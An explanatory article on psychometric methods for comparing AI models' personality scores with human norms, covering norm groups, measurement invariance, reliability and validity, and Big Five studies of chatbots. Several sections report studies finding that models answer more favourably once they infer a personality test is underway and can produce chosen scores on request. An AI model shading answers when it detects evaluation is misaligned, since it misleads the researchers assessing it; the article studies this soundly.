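# Comparing AI models' dispositions with human population norms

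## How a test score is compared with a population

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure psychological attributes such as intelligence, personality and values. One of its standard methods assesses where a person stands on a trait by comparing their test score with the scores of a reference population. Researchers now give the same tests to AI language models, and some interpret the results as though a model could be ranked among people, for example as more agreeable than average or less cautious than most adults. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and describes a fast-growing field whose studies are often isolated from one another. It concludes that a study has limited scientific value if it only administers a questionnaire and reports the score. The score rests on assumptions that psychologists worked out for human respondents, and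 researchers need to recheck each assumption when the respondent is software.

The attributes being compared are dispositions, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. An assistant that can write a convincing lie but almost never does has the ability to lie but not the disposition.

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, and writes by choosing one after another. A base model is trained only to make these predictions, using a very large body of text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone testing an assistant also has to set its system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, and its sampling temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable wording.

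### Norm groups, z-scores and percentiles

A standardised test puts the same items to every respondent under the same instructions and scores the answers by the same rule. Its makers give it to a large sample of people, the norm group, and record the mean score and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean. Later respondents can then receive a norm-referenced score, which states a position within the norm group. The simplest is the z-score:

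z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the respondent's score, m is the norm group's mean and s is its standard deviation. The rest of this section uses an invented example. Suppose a caution questionnaire has answers from 1 to 5, the norm group's mean is 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a model scores 4.4. Then z = (4.4 − 3.5) / 0.6 = 1.5, so the model's score is 1.5 standard deviations above the norm group's mean.

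A percentile is the percentage of the norm group that scored lower than the respondent. Testers can find it by counting the lower scores plus half of any ties, or they can calculate it from the z-score if the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Under that assumption, a z of 1.5 falls at the 93rd percentile. Percentiles are easy to understand, but equal differences in score don't produce equal differences in percentile. Moving from z = 0 to z = 0.5 takes a respondent past 19 percent of the population, while moving from 1.5 to 2.0 takes it past only about 4 percent. Some models score so far out in the tail that an even more extreme score would hardly change their percentile.

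Both figures depend on who is in the norm group. Against a group of airline pilots with a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (also invented), the same score of 4.4 gives z = 0.6 and the 73rd percentile. The Oregon Research Institute, which maintains a widely used public pool of personality items, advises against using ready-made norms because users can seldom identify a population that their respondents represent. It recommends local norms, computed from the respondent's own group. A language model belongs to no human group, so anyone who compares it with students, online volunteers or the adults of one country has to justify that choice on grounds other than membership.

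A norm-referenced score also does not show whether a model meets a required standard. A model at the 93rd percentile for honesty, in a population that lies often, may still be too dishonest to handle someone's accounts. And if the whole population became more honest, percentiles would not show the change, since half of the people would still score below the median. A rubric-referenced score avoids both problems by comparing answers with described levels instead of with a population. In a driving test, for example, the examiner checks whether each candidate can do certain things, so every candidate may pass or every candidate may fail. For caution, one level might be "acts without checking" and a higher one "checks before any step that cannot be undone". Such a score has meaning for a model even if no human ever took the test. However, someone must write and justify the levels, and the score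 does not show how common each level is among people. Testers sometimes report both kinds of score for the same answers.

### Latent traits and the models that link them to answers

An average of questionnaire answers is a summary of what someone ticked. To treat it as a measure of caution, a psychologist assumes a latent trait: an unobserved quantity, inferred from answers or behaviour, that is supposed to explain them. A measurement model spells out the link between the trait and each answer. For answers on a graded scale the usual choice is the linear factor model:

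x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x is the respondent's score on one item, and θ (theta) is the respondent's level on the latent trait, commonly scaled so that the average person is at 0 and one standard deviation is 1. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected score for someone at θ = 0. The loading λ (lambda) is the amount by which the expected score rises for each unit of the trait, and the error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affected the answer. Every item has its own intercept and loading. If an item such as "I read the instructions before I start" had an intercept of 3.2 and a loading of 0.5, the expected score would be 3.2 for an average person and 4.2 for a person two standard deviations above average.

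*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) presents the same model in matrix form for several traits at once, using a table of loadings with one row per item and one column per trait. If the items and traits are standardised and the traits are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between an item and a trait. A well-built test has large loadings where the underlying theory predicts them and loadings near zero elsewhere. Some loadings are negative by design. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I often act before I think", indicates a low level of the trait, so the tester flips the score (5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2) before averaging.

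Many tests record only two outcomes: the respondent agrees or disagrees, takes the risky option or declines it. A straight line fits such data badly, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Item response theory replaces the line with an S-shaped curve, and in its two-parameter logistic model the probability of the keyed outcome is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The location b, which ability testers call difficulty, is the trait level at which the probability is one half. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises around b, and so how sharply the item separates respondents just below b from those just above it. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the probability is 0.18 for a respondent at θ = 0, 0.50 at θ = 1 and 0.82 at θ = 2. Jo and Wilson (2026) instead write the curve as σ(aθ − b) in *Position*, a paper on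 the assumptions behind AI benchmarks, so their b equals a times the b used here.

The choice of model has consequences for the ranking. As Jo and Wilson point out, two AI systems with the same number of correct answers can receive different trait estimates under item response theory, because a miss on a highly discriminating item counts for more than a miss on a weak one. A plain average treats all items as equally informative. (The logistic curve here rises in one direction only. A two-sided version, for traits where too much is as bad as too little, comes up later in connection with caution.)

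### When equal scores mean equal trait levels

Suppose a person and a model both score 4.4. They have the same level of caution only if the questionnaire translates caution into answers in the same way for both. Psychometricians call this property measurement invariance. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, set two requirements: the answers must depend on one and the same attribute in every group, and the mathematical function that leads from trait to answers must not differ between groups. Sühr and colleagues write it as

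F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of answers x, w is the trait level and v is the sub-population. Once the trait level is known, learning which group the respondent comes from should add nothing to a prediction of the answers. They also draw attention to something in the definition that is easy to pass over. It covers only populations that have the trait, so anyone who gives a model a human personality test has already assumed that the model possesses personality in the human sense.

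Invariance comes in levels, and each level allows more comparisons than the one below it. Researchers usually test the levels in order, by fitting the factor model to both groups at once and requiring more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step.

Configural invariance, the lowest level, requires the test to have the same number of factors in both groups, with each factor measured by the same items. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, if this requirement is not met, either the test measures different things in the two groups or different items measure the same thing, and scale scores cannot be compared. Meeting it shows little more than that the test has a similar structure in both groups.

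Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal. A one-unit rise in the trait then has the same meaning in each group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of values surveys in Europe, states that this makes covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients comparable. A researcher could then ask whether caution goes with fewer risky choices as strongly among models as among people. If the loadings differ, no simple correction can fix the scores, because the size of the error depends on the trait level that the test is meant to measure. For example, if the loading were 0.6 for people and 0.3 for models, with equal intercepts, a model would score the same as an equally cautious person at θ = 0 but 0.6 points lower at θ = 2.

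Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only here do comparisons of averages become legitimate. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a clinical study, describes it as the minimum for comparing latent means between groups. The reason is visible in the factor model. If the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ by an amount d, the expected gap between two groups on an item is

gap = λ(θ₁ − θ₂) + d

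where θ₁ and θ₂ are the groups' mean trait levels. The data show the gap. Nothing in it reveals how much came from the trait and how much from d. (A stricter level still requires equal error variances, but comparisons of means do not depend on it.)

The difference between metric and scalar invariance matters in ordinary human research. *Measurement invariance of the PROMIS emotional distress and subjective well-being domains* compares autistic teenagers with teenagers in the general population on health questionnaires. The depression and positive affect scales reached scalar invariance, so similar scores imply similar levels in both groups. The anger and psychological stress scales reached only metric invariance. A clinician can still track anger within the autistic group, but should not conclude from a higher average that autistic teenagers are angrier than their peers.

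A norm-referenced score for a model compares levels across groups, so it needs scalar invariance between models and people. In the invented example, if models score 0.6 points higher than people at the same trait level, perhaps because post-training has made them choose the socially approved end of the scale, the comparable score is 4.4 − 0.6 = 3.8. The corrected z is then (3.8 − 3.5) / 0.6 = 0.5. The model drops from the 93rd percentile to the 69th, from strikingly cautious to a little above average, although its answers are the same. If the offset is the same for every model, it doesn't change their order, so a ranking of models can be sound even when their human percentiles are wrong.

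Borsboom sets no fixed limit on a tolerable offset, because the importance of a bias depends on the size of the effect being studied. An offset of 0.06 would move the model in the example only from the 93rd to the 92nd percentile, whereas the offset of 0.6 accounts for two thirds of its apparent distance from the average person. Borsboom adds that theories in the social sciences seldom predict the size of an effect, and that when a theory predicts only that the effect is not zero, even a tiny bias can produce a false conclusion. He therefore considers research on invariance a prerequisite for any comparison of means. Full invariance is not always necessary, since a subset of items that function alike in both groups can anchor the comparison.

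### Differential item functioning

One can also check for the same problem one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning when respondents who have the same trait level but belong to different groups have different expected answers to it. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, uses an equivalent test for bias, which is whether the item is still related to group membership after accounting for the trait. In the logistic model this means that a or b differs between groups. If b were 1 for people and 0 for models, with a = 1.5 in both, a person of average caution would give the cautious answer with probability 0.18 and an equally cautious model with probability 0.50. A difference in b alone favours one group at every trait level, while a difference in a makes the curves cross, so the item favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers.

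Borsboom's commentary discusses the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test of cognitive functioning. Five research teams used different statistical methods to analyse the same data from English and Spanish speakers. They agreed on 9 of the 21 items, finding that five worked the same way in both languages and four did not. Three of the four, which concern the season, the state and the city, were easier for English speakers. The fourth, which requires the patient to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", was easier for Spanish speakers. The phrase is a tongue-twister in English, but its Spanish translation is easy to say, so the item works differently even though the words correspond. Similarly, an item about parties or unpaid bills, written for people with bodies and bank accounts, could work differently when given to an AI model, which has neither.

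The biases in that examination cancelled almost perfectly in the total score. Dropping the four worst items might well have made the total more biased, because the remaining biases might no longer have cancelled. Personality questionnaires can use the same kind of cancellation deliberately. A respondent who agrees with everything gains points on ordinary items and loses them on reverse-keyed ones. If a questionnaire has equal numbers of each, the habit doesn't change the average, provided it affects both kinds of item equally.

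The effect of bias depends on its source as well as its size. An awkward translation may bias comparisons between groups but still rank people correctly within each group. An item that also depends on a second attribute, as the question about the state may depend on education, distorts the ranking within each group too. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the source or size of bias. Exact invariance requires parameters to be equal across groups, which they almost never are, so with enough data nearly every item will fail a significance test.

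Tests of invariance need a range of respondents in each group, but it is unclear what counts as a respondent when the subject is a model. Sühr and colleagues, whose own comparison of models with people failed such a test, ask whether a model such as GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a different member. Researchers who report a percentile for a named model treat it as an individual, while those who instruct it to play a hundred characters and then run a factor analysis on the results treat it as a population. Results from the second approach show how the model portrays human variety, which differs from how the assistant behaves when it has not been assigned a role.

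### Reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest of these frameworks, splits an observed score into a true score and an error: X = T + E. The true score T is the average the respondent would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error E averages zero and is unrelated to T. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, or Var(T) / Var(X). Psychologists estimate it by repeating the test, comparing raters, or measuring agreement among items within one sitting. The traditional index of agreement among items is Cronbach's alpha, though *Assessing mathematics anxiety with the AMAS* notes that methodologists increasingly recommend McDonald's omega instead.

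Reliability determines how precisely a percentile can be reported. If the invented caution questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80 in the norm group, a fifth of the variance in its scores would be error, and the typical error would be 0.6 × √0.20, or about 0.27 points. A score of 4.4, give or take 0.27, would range from the 85th percentile to the 97th. This calculation also assumes that the model's score has the same error as a human's. Borsboom observes that the group with less reliable scores shows weaker correlations with everything else. A questionnaire may therefore seem to predict behaviour worse in models merely because their answers are noisier.

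Jo and Wilson argue that the classical assumption about error does not hold for AI systems, because a model's answers change systematically with the phrasing of an item, the temperature and the system prompt. They propose adding a term to the equation for each of these, alongside the one for random error. Repeating a question reduces random error but not the systematic shifts. A researcher who asks the same question a thousand times under one system prompt therefore gets a precise figure for that prompt, which may not hold under another.

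High reliability is not evidence that a test measures the trait it is named after. A habit of agreeing affects answers systematically, so it can make a questionnaire look more consistent if agreeing with any item moves the score in the same direction. *Validity and Truth* points out that in classical test theory, every test measures its own true score by definition. That doesn't show that the true score on a test of caution has anything to do with caution.

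### Construct validity

Validity is a separate matter. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which Lane quotes in *Validity Evidence for Assessments*, defines it as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" that a proposed use requires. The modern discussion began with Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests have an obvious criterion. For example, an employer who uses a puzzle to select workers cares only whether it predicts good work. But no single observation can settle which of two people is more anxious or more honest. Cronbach and Meehl called such a postulated attribute a construct, and held that it gets its meaning from a network of laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Researchers validate a test of a construct by deriving predictions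 from this network and checking them.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That result alone could mean the test measures either anxiety or academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. This pattern would be expected if the test measured anxiety but not if it measured ambition, so the anxiety interpretation gains support. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, however, that investigators adopt a construct and never demonstrate it to be correct. They also required a theory explicit enough for others to reject, because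 researchers may use the same word differently. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can validate a test for one and refute it for the other.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the older kinds of validity into a single concept. He treated validity as a property of what the scores mean, which depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. Whether that meaning holds across groups therefore always remains an open question. On this view, even decades of human data cannot validate a questionnaire for use on language models. Messick named two ways a test can go wrong. It may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it may pick up something irrelevant, such as a response habit or familiarity with the material. Familiarity is a concern for models because published questionnaires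 may well be in their training text.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected that all this had made validity too much a matter of correlations. They proposed that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. By this definition, a test of caution would be valid for a model only if something inside the model functioned as caution and produced its answers. Ye and colleagues use "construct", for language models, to mean a systematic pattern in the responses, with no claim about an inner state. That is sensible for describing models but hard to reconcile with the use of human norms, because a percentile places the model on a scale of a trait that people have, and a model's responses could match the human pattern for quite different reasons.

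Whichever definition one prefers, there are several main kinds of evidence. Evidence about content concerns whether the items sample the whole domain and make sense for the respondent. An item about locking the front door covers part of human caution, but it isn't relevant to a chatbot's. Evidence about structure concerns whether the items correlate with each other as the theory requires, which can be tested with the factor model. Evidence about relations to other measures concerns whether scores correlate strongly with tests of the same construct and weakly with tests of different ones, as in the anxiety example.

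The remaining kind is the prediction of behaviour outside the test. It matters most for an AI system, since people mostly care how an assistant describes itself as a sign of what it will do. Self-report, a respondent's own answers about how it usually behaves, thinks or feels, is especially open to doubt here. Cronbach and Meehl recommended giving the test under different directions, such as "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer". Scores that vary widely between directions are poor evidence of typical behaviour. Changing a model's system prompt is much the same experiment. They also took a rule about coaching from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. A test keeps its validity if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but it was a poor measure if coaching raises only the score. Post-training can act as coaching in this sense. A model that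 has learned to describe itself as careful may not have learned to check a file before deleting it, and the only way to find out is to record what it does with files.

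## Big Five questionnaires answered by chatbots and scored against people

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Extraversion covers sociability, activity and a taste for stimulation. Agreeableness covers empathy, cooperation and tolerance, and conscientiousness covers responsibility, organisation and persistence towards a goal. Neuroticism is emotional instability and sensitivity to stress, and psychologists often report its opposite, emotional stability. Openness to experience covers curiosity, creativity and readiness for new ideas. The scheme rests on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language has words for the important differences between people. Factor analyses of people's ratings on pairs of adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", yield the five traits.

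The Big Five traits were supposed to be neutral descriptions, but Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* that people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four. Anyone who wants to make a good impression on a Big Five questionnaire therefore knows roughly how to answer.

### From 44 answers to a percentile

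In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used a simple version of the procedure on three OpenAI models. They used the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", with eight to ten for each trait. They presented the statements one at a time and told the model to answer with a number from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). If it replied with anything else, they asked again. They scored the answers by the standard rules, which give one average per trait. Because a model's answers vary by chance, they ran the questionnaire 20 times per model and averaged the results.

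Sakai and colleagues report the models' scores alongside published human means and standard deviations. The z-scores and percentiles in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that human scores are normally distributed.

| Trait | People: mean (SD) | GPT-3.5-turbo: mean (z) | GPT-4o: mean (z) | GPT-5: mean (z) | GPT-5: percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.58 (0.91) | 4.68 (1.06) | 4.69 (1.08) | 86 |
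| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.06 (0.70) | 4.12 (0.78) | 4.69 (1.56) | 94 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.78 (0.67) | 3.15 (−0.03) | 3.10 (−0.09) | 46 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.24 (0.81) | 4.27 (0.85) | 4.27 (0.85) | 80 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 1.96 (−1.23) | 1.98 (−1.20) | 2.11 (−1.06) | 14 |

By this measure, GPT-5 scores as more conscientious than 94 percent of people and calmer than 86 percent, with average extraversion. The percentiles are rough, partly because the scale stops at 5, so even the maximum openness score would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above the human mean.

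Sakai and colleagues also read the small spread in each model's trait scores as a sign that the model has a stable personality. Over 20 runs, a model's scores had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39, against 0.66 to 0.90 for people. But the human figures measure how much people differ from one another, while the model figures measure how much one model's scores vary under a fixed prompt. The proper human comparison would be one person taking the test 20 times.

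### The case for the practice

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument for giving such tests to models on their training text, which contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and prejudices. A model picks up a profile from these traces, and the profile may affect its output when, say, a company uses the model to screen job applicants. Since questionnaires consist of language, a model can answer them, and its answers may reveal tendencies that would otherwise stay hidden. Pellert and colleagues call the traits metaphorical and say that models mimic human characteristics.

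Pellert and colleagues applied the Big Five Inventory (BFI) to older language models from the BERT family, which classify text and do not hold conversations. For each BFI item, they had the model estimate how strongly the statement implied each answer label, then turned the probabilities into a score. The method involves no random sampling, so the same model always gives the same result. The six English models all scored fairly high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism. Some multilingual models had different profiles in English and German, an early sign that scores can change with language. The researchers acknowledged that evidence was still needed to link a model's profile to its behaviour in later tasks.

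In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Their main instrument was the IPIP-NEO, a public questionnaire with 300 items. They also used the BFI to measure the same traits, and 11 tests to measure related attributes such as aggression, mood and creativity.

A reliability or validity coefficient requires many respondents who differ from each other, so Serapio-García and colleagues created them by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of wording the answer scale. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents, who each answered 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The model saw each item separately, so no answer could affect the next. The researchers compared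 the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of asking it to write a reply.

Post-training made the largest difference to reliability. PaLM 62B, a base model with 62 billion parameters, had alpha coefficients between −0.55 and 0.67 on the IPIP-NEO subscales, so its answers to items on the same trait were often inconsistent. Flan-PaLM 62B, the same model after training to follow instructions, had reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s.

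Scores on the two questionnaires followed the same pattern. The average correlation between matching traits was 0.90 for GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest PaLM model. It was close to zero for the Llama 2 base models but 0.59 to 0.82 for their chat versions. Serapio-García and colleagues also required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o met this requirement with a difference of 0.48. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, with a difference of 0.28, although its average correlation between matching traits was 0.84. Many correlations with the other tests resembled those in human research. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity.

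These figures measure how coherently the larger instruction-trained models play many different characters, not the personality of the assistant users meet. A model trained on enough text in which talkative people tend to be described as lively could produce the expected correlations from these word associations. Serapio-García and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that the abilities that help a model follow instructions and understand language also help it emulate personality. High validity coefficients would then depend partly on reading comprehension.

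They also tested whether questionnaire scores matched behaviour outside the questionnaire. They wrote prompts that set a trait at one of nine levels, combining 104 trait adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models tested, the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. They then told four of the most capable models, one from each of four families, to write social media posts under the same 2,250 descriptions of characters, and used a separate text-analysis tool to estimate personality from the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated 0.67 on average with the estimates from the text, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

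That comparison favours the models. Many things besides a person's traits affect what they post. Here the researchers put the same description, with adjectives such as "extremely talkative", before both the questionnaire and the writing task. The description could produce a correlation between the two even if the questionnaire revealed nothing about the model's own tendencies. The characters were also spread evenly from one extreme of a trait to the other, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider range normally raises a correlation. The experiment is good evidence that instructions about personality carry over from one task to another, but it doesn't show whether an unprompted assistant's score predicts its behaviour.

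The later journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), still calls the measurements reliable and valid only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Other researchers have sometimes dropped this restriction. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of bias in the characters that models invent, reports general support for the validity and reliability of personality tests for language models, although it also cites three papers that argue against self-report tests.

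### Seven models and 70 people

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared chatbots with people directly in a November 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. According to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Chatbots with personality?*, they gave German questionnaires on the Big Five and self-esteem to 70 people and seven models: ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama-3, Orca 2 and Phi-3. Over ten rounds of questions per model, the models' self-descriptions were fairly stable, and they scored higher than the people's on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. In data from Sakai and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ from the human averages in the same directions, by roughly 0.8 to 1.6 standard deviations.

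The Mainz researchers also asked open questions about interests, hopes and behaviour under stress, and had ten people and six chatbots judge personality from the answers. The human judges rated the models' texts higher than those written by people on every trait, especially emotional stability. This agrees with the questionnaire results but doesn't independently confirm them, because a chatbot that describes itself favourably on a rating scale is likely to do so in prose as well.

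A norm group of 70 is large enough for some comparisons and too small for others. If the 70 were a random sample of a population, the standard error of their mean would be the standard deviation divided by √70, or 0.12 standard deviations. The population mean would probably lie within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the sample mean, so a gap of 0.8 could hardly come from chance in the choice of people. A percentile needs more data because it also depends on the standard deviation, which the researchers have to estimate from the same 70 people. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of a z-score from a sample of n people is approximately

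SE(z) = √(1/n + z²/(2n))

With n = 70 and z = 1.5, the standard error is 0.17, so a 95 percent interval runs from about 1.16 to 1.84, or from the 88th percentile to the 97th. Only seven of the 70 people score in the top tenth, where the models' scores tend to fall, so the sample provides little information about that range. Separate norms for women and men, or for different age groups, would be even less precise.

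The formula also assumes a random sample from a known population. A sample of 70 people that doesn't represent German adults would give a biased mean, even if the standard error were small. Running each of the seven models ten times yields 70 questionnaires, but the sample still contains only seven models. More runs would make the estimates of each model's scores more precise, but they wouldn't make the seven models more representative of chatbots in general.

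### Do models simply answer favourably?

All of these differences are in the direction most people would find flattering. Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for the habit of shading answers towards what society approves of. People do it too, and their answers in a norm group include some of it. If models do it more than people, the excess shifts their scores relative to people's and distorts their percentiles.

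Salecha and colleagues tested for the effect without needing to know a model's true personality. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, varied the number of items per batch, and started a new session for each batch. If answers depended only on the items' content, batch size should make no difference. But when GPT-4 received 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores rose from 3.25 to 4.20 for conscientiousness and from 3.64 to 4.41 for agreeableness, and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 for neuroticism. The shift averaged 1.20 human standard deviations across the five traits, enough to move a respondent from the 50th percentile to the 88th.

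All eight models in the cross-model comparison scored more favourably when they were given ten questionnaire items at a time instead of one. The shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Within model families, larger and more recent models generally shifted more.

Salecha and colleagues attribute the effect to models inferring that someone is testing their personality. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, whose scores shifted less, did so 55 and 45 percent of the time. But a larger batch also lets a model adjust each answer to the ones before it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey and then showed it a single item. Its scores moved about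 as far as they did with five unlabelled items. Consistency with earlier answers can't explain that result, although it may contribute to the further shift in larger batches.

The researchers also tested several technical explanations. Paraphrasing the items left the shift about the same size, so recall of the published wording is an unlikely cause. Shuffling the items in three ways and raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 both had little effect. Reversing every item by adding a negation had a larger effect, cutting GPT-4's shift from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations. A tendency to agree with statements may therefore account for part of the original shift, but a substantial shift remained. This tendency is distinct from response bias, in which a model prefers one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. Internal consistency stayed high throughout, with alpha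 above 0.8 for each trait, so it did not reveal how heavily the scores depended on batch size.

The shift of 1.20 standard deviations matters for the percentiles because it is larger than most of the gaps between models and people in the data of Sakai and colleagues. The experiments used different models and procedures, so nobody can simply subtract one figure from the other. But an apparent difference of one standard deviation from the average person is no larger than the change that a few extra items in the prompt produced in GPT-4. The one-item condition is another test condition, with fewer clues about the purpose of the questions, so it does not reveal a true score to which the others could be corrected.

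Favourable answering does not fully explain the scores. High extraversion is also desirable, so a general tendency to answer favourably would have raised it along with the other traits, yet GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost exactly at the human average. Post-training may reward patience and reliability more than sociability, or items about social life may not apply well to a chatbot.

### Evidence that models recognise the questionnaires

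In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested what 21 models know about four common questionnaires, including the BFI. When asked to match each item with the trait it measures, the models had an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1, while guessing would score about 0.2 on the BFI. When the researchers hid the key word of an item, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. When asked to reproduce an item from its number alone, the models on average wrote something no closer to the original than a general description of the trait.

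Most models can therefore identify what the items measure even when they can't recite them. They need not have memorised the questionnaire to do this, because it takes little training to see that "is talkative" concerns extraversion. How a model identifies the trait makes little difference to the problem of favourable answering.

Han and colleagues also asked the models to answer so as to get a specified score. On average over the four questionnaires, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points and GPT-4o, an older model, missed by 0.77. Random answers to a five-point questionnaire would miss by 1.73. The newer model's greater control over its score on this task gives testers more reason to worry, but a model that can produce a chosen profile on request may not do so when nobody asks.

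Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, adapted an experiment that psychologists use to study faking by job applicants. They gave nine models 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered as each character twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. Okada and colleagues calculated the effect on a trait as

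d = (mean shift) / (standard deviation of the shifts)

with both quantities taken over the 50 characters. On ordinary rating scales the shift towards favourable answers was consistently large. (Its unit is the variation in the shifts, so it can't be set beside the human standard deviations of Salecha and colleagues.)

The researchers then tried to make a favourable answer harder to find. They arranged 60 statements in 30 pairs. Each pair joined statements about two different traits that sounded similarly desirable, differing by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. The model had to say which statement described the character better, and by how much. Since both options sounded about equally good, an instruction to impress gave the model little basis for choosing. The shift became much smaller, and the scores still largely recovered the profiles that the researchers had written, though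 the balance between reducing the shift and recovering the profiles differed from model to model.

If a tester scores paired statements by counting the ones a respondent chose, every choice in favour of one trait is a choice against another, so everyone's trait scores add up to the same total. Such scores can show that someone is more agreeable than conscientious, but not that they are more agreeable than someone else. Okada and colleagues avoided this problem with an item response model in which each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the respondent's level of the trait it measures, and the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. This makes scores comparable between respondents in principle. Converting them into human percentiles would still require giving the paired questionnaire to people and showing that it works the same way for people and chatbots.

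### Item order, rewording and conversation history

The Mainz researchers and Sakai and colleagues both found fairly stable scores when they repeated a questionnaire. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues also varied the presentation, using 250 random item orders and 100 rewordings of each item. They gave the BFI and a 27-item test of manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits to more than two dozen models and collected over two million answers. For most experiments they set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation, and they usually kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

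Reordering alone changed the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points for individual items on the five-point scale. Rewording the items as well was tested on 23 models. It increased the variation in the four with at least 50 billion parameters but had no clear effect in the 19 smaller ones.

The figure of 0.3 points is for single items, but a percentile is based on the average of about nine. If the items vary independently, the nine-item average varies by 0.3/√9 = 0.1 points, or 0.14 human standard deviations for agreeableness in the norms that Sakai and colleagues used. A change of that size in either direction would move a model at the 80th percentile to about the 76th or the 84th. If a new order moves all the items in the same direction, the average also moves by 0.3 points, and the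 range widens to between the 67th and the 90th. The favourable shift that Salecha and colleagues found moved whole traits in this way, so the first range may be too narrow.

When Tosato and colleagues kept earlier exchanges in the conversation, answers became more variable in the smaller models and more consistent in the larger ones. A small model's percentile may therefore depend on whether the tester starts a new conversation for each item, a choice that would hardly matter with a human respondent.

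Models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude families generally varied more in their item answers between runs when they wrote out a chain of reasoning first. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification each time, which leads it to a different answer. Most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models also gave their chosen answers a higher probability when they reasoned, so a model's confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it would repeat it.

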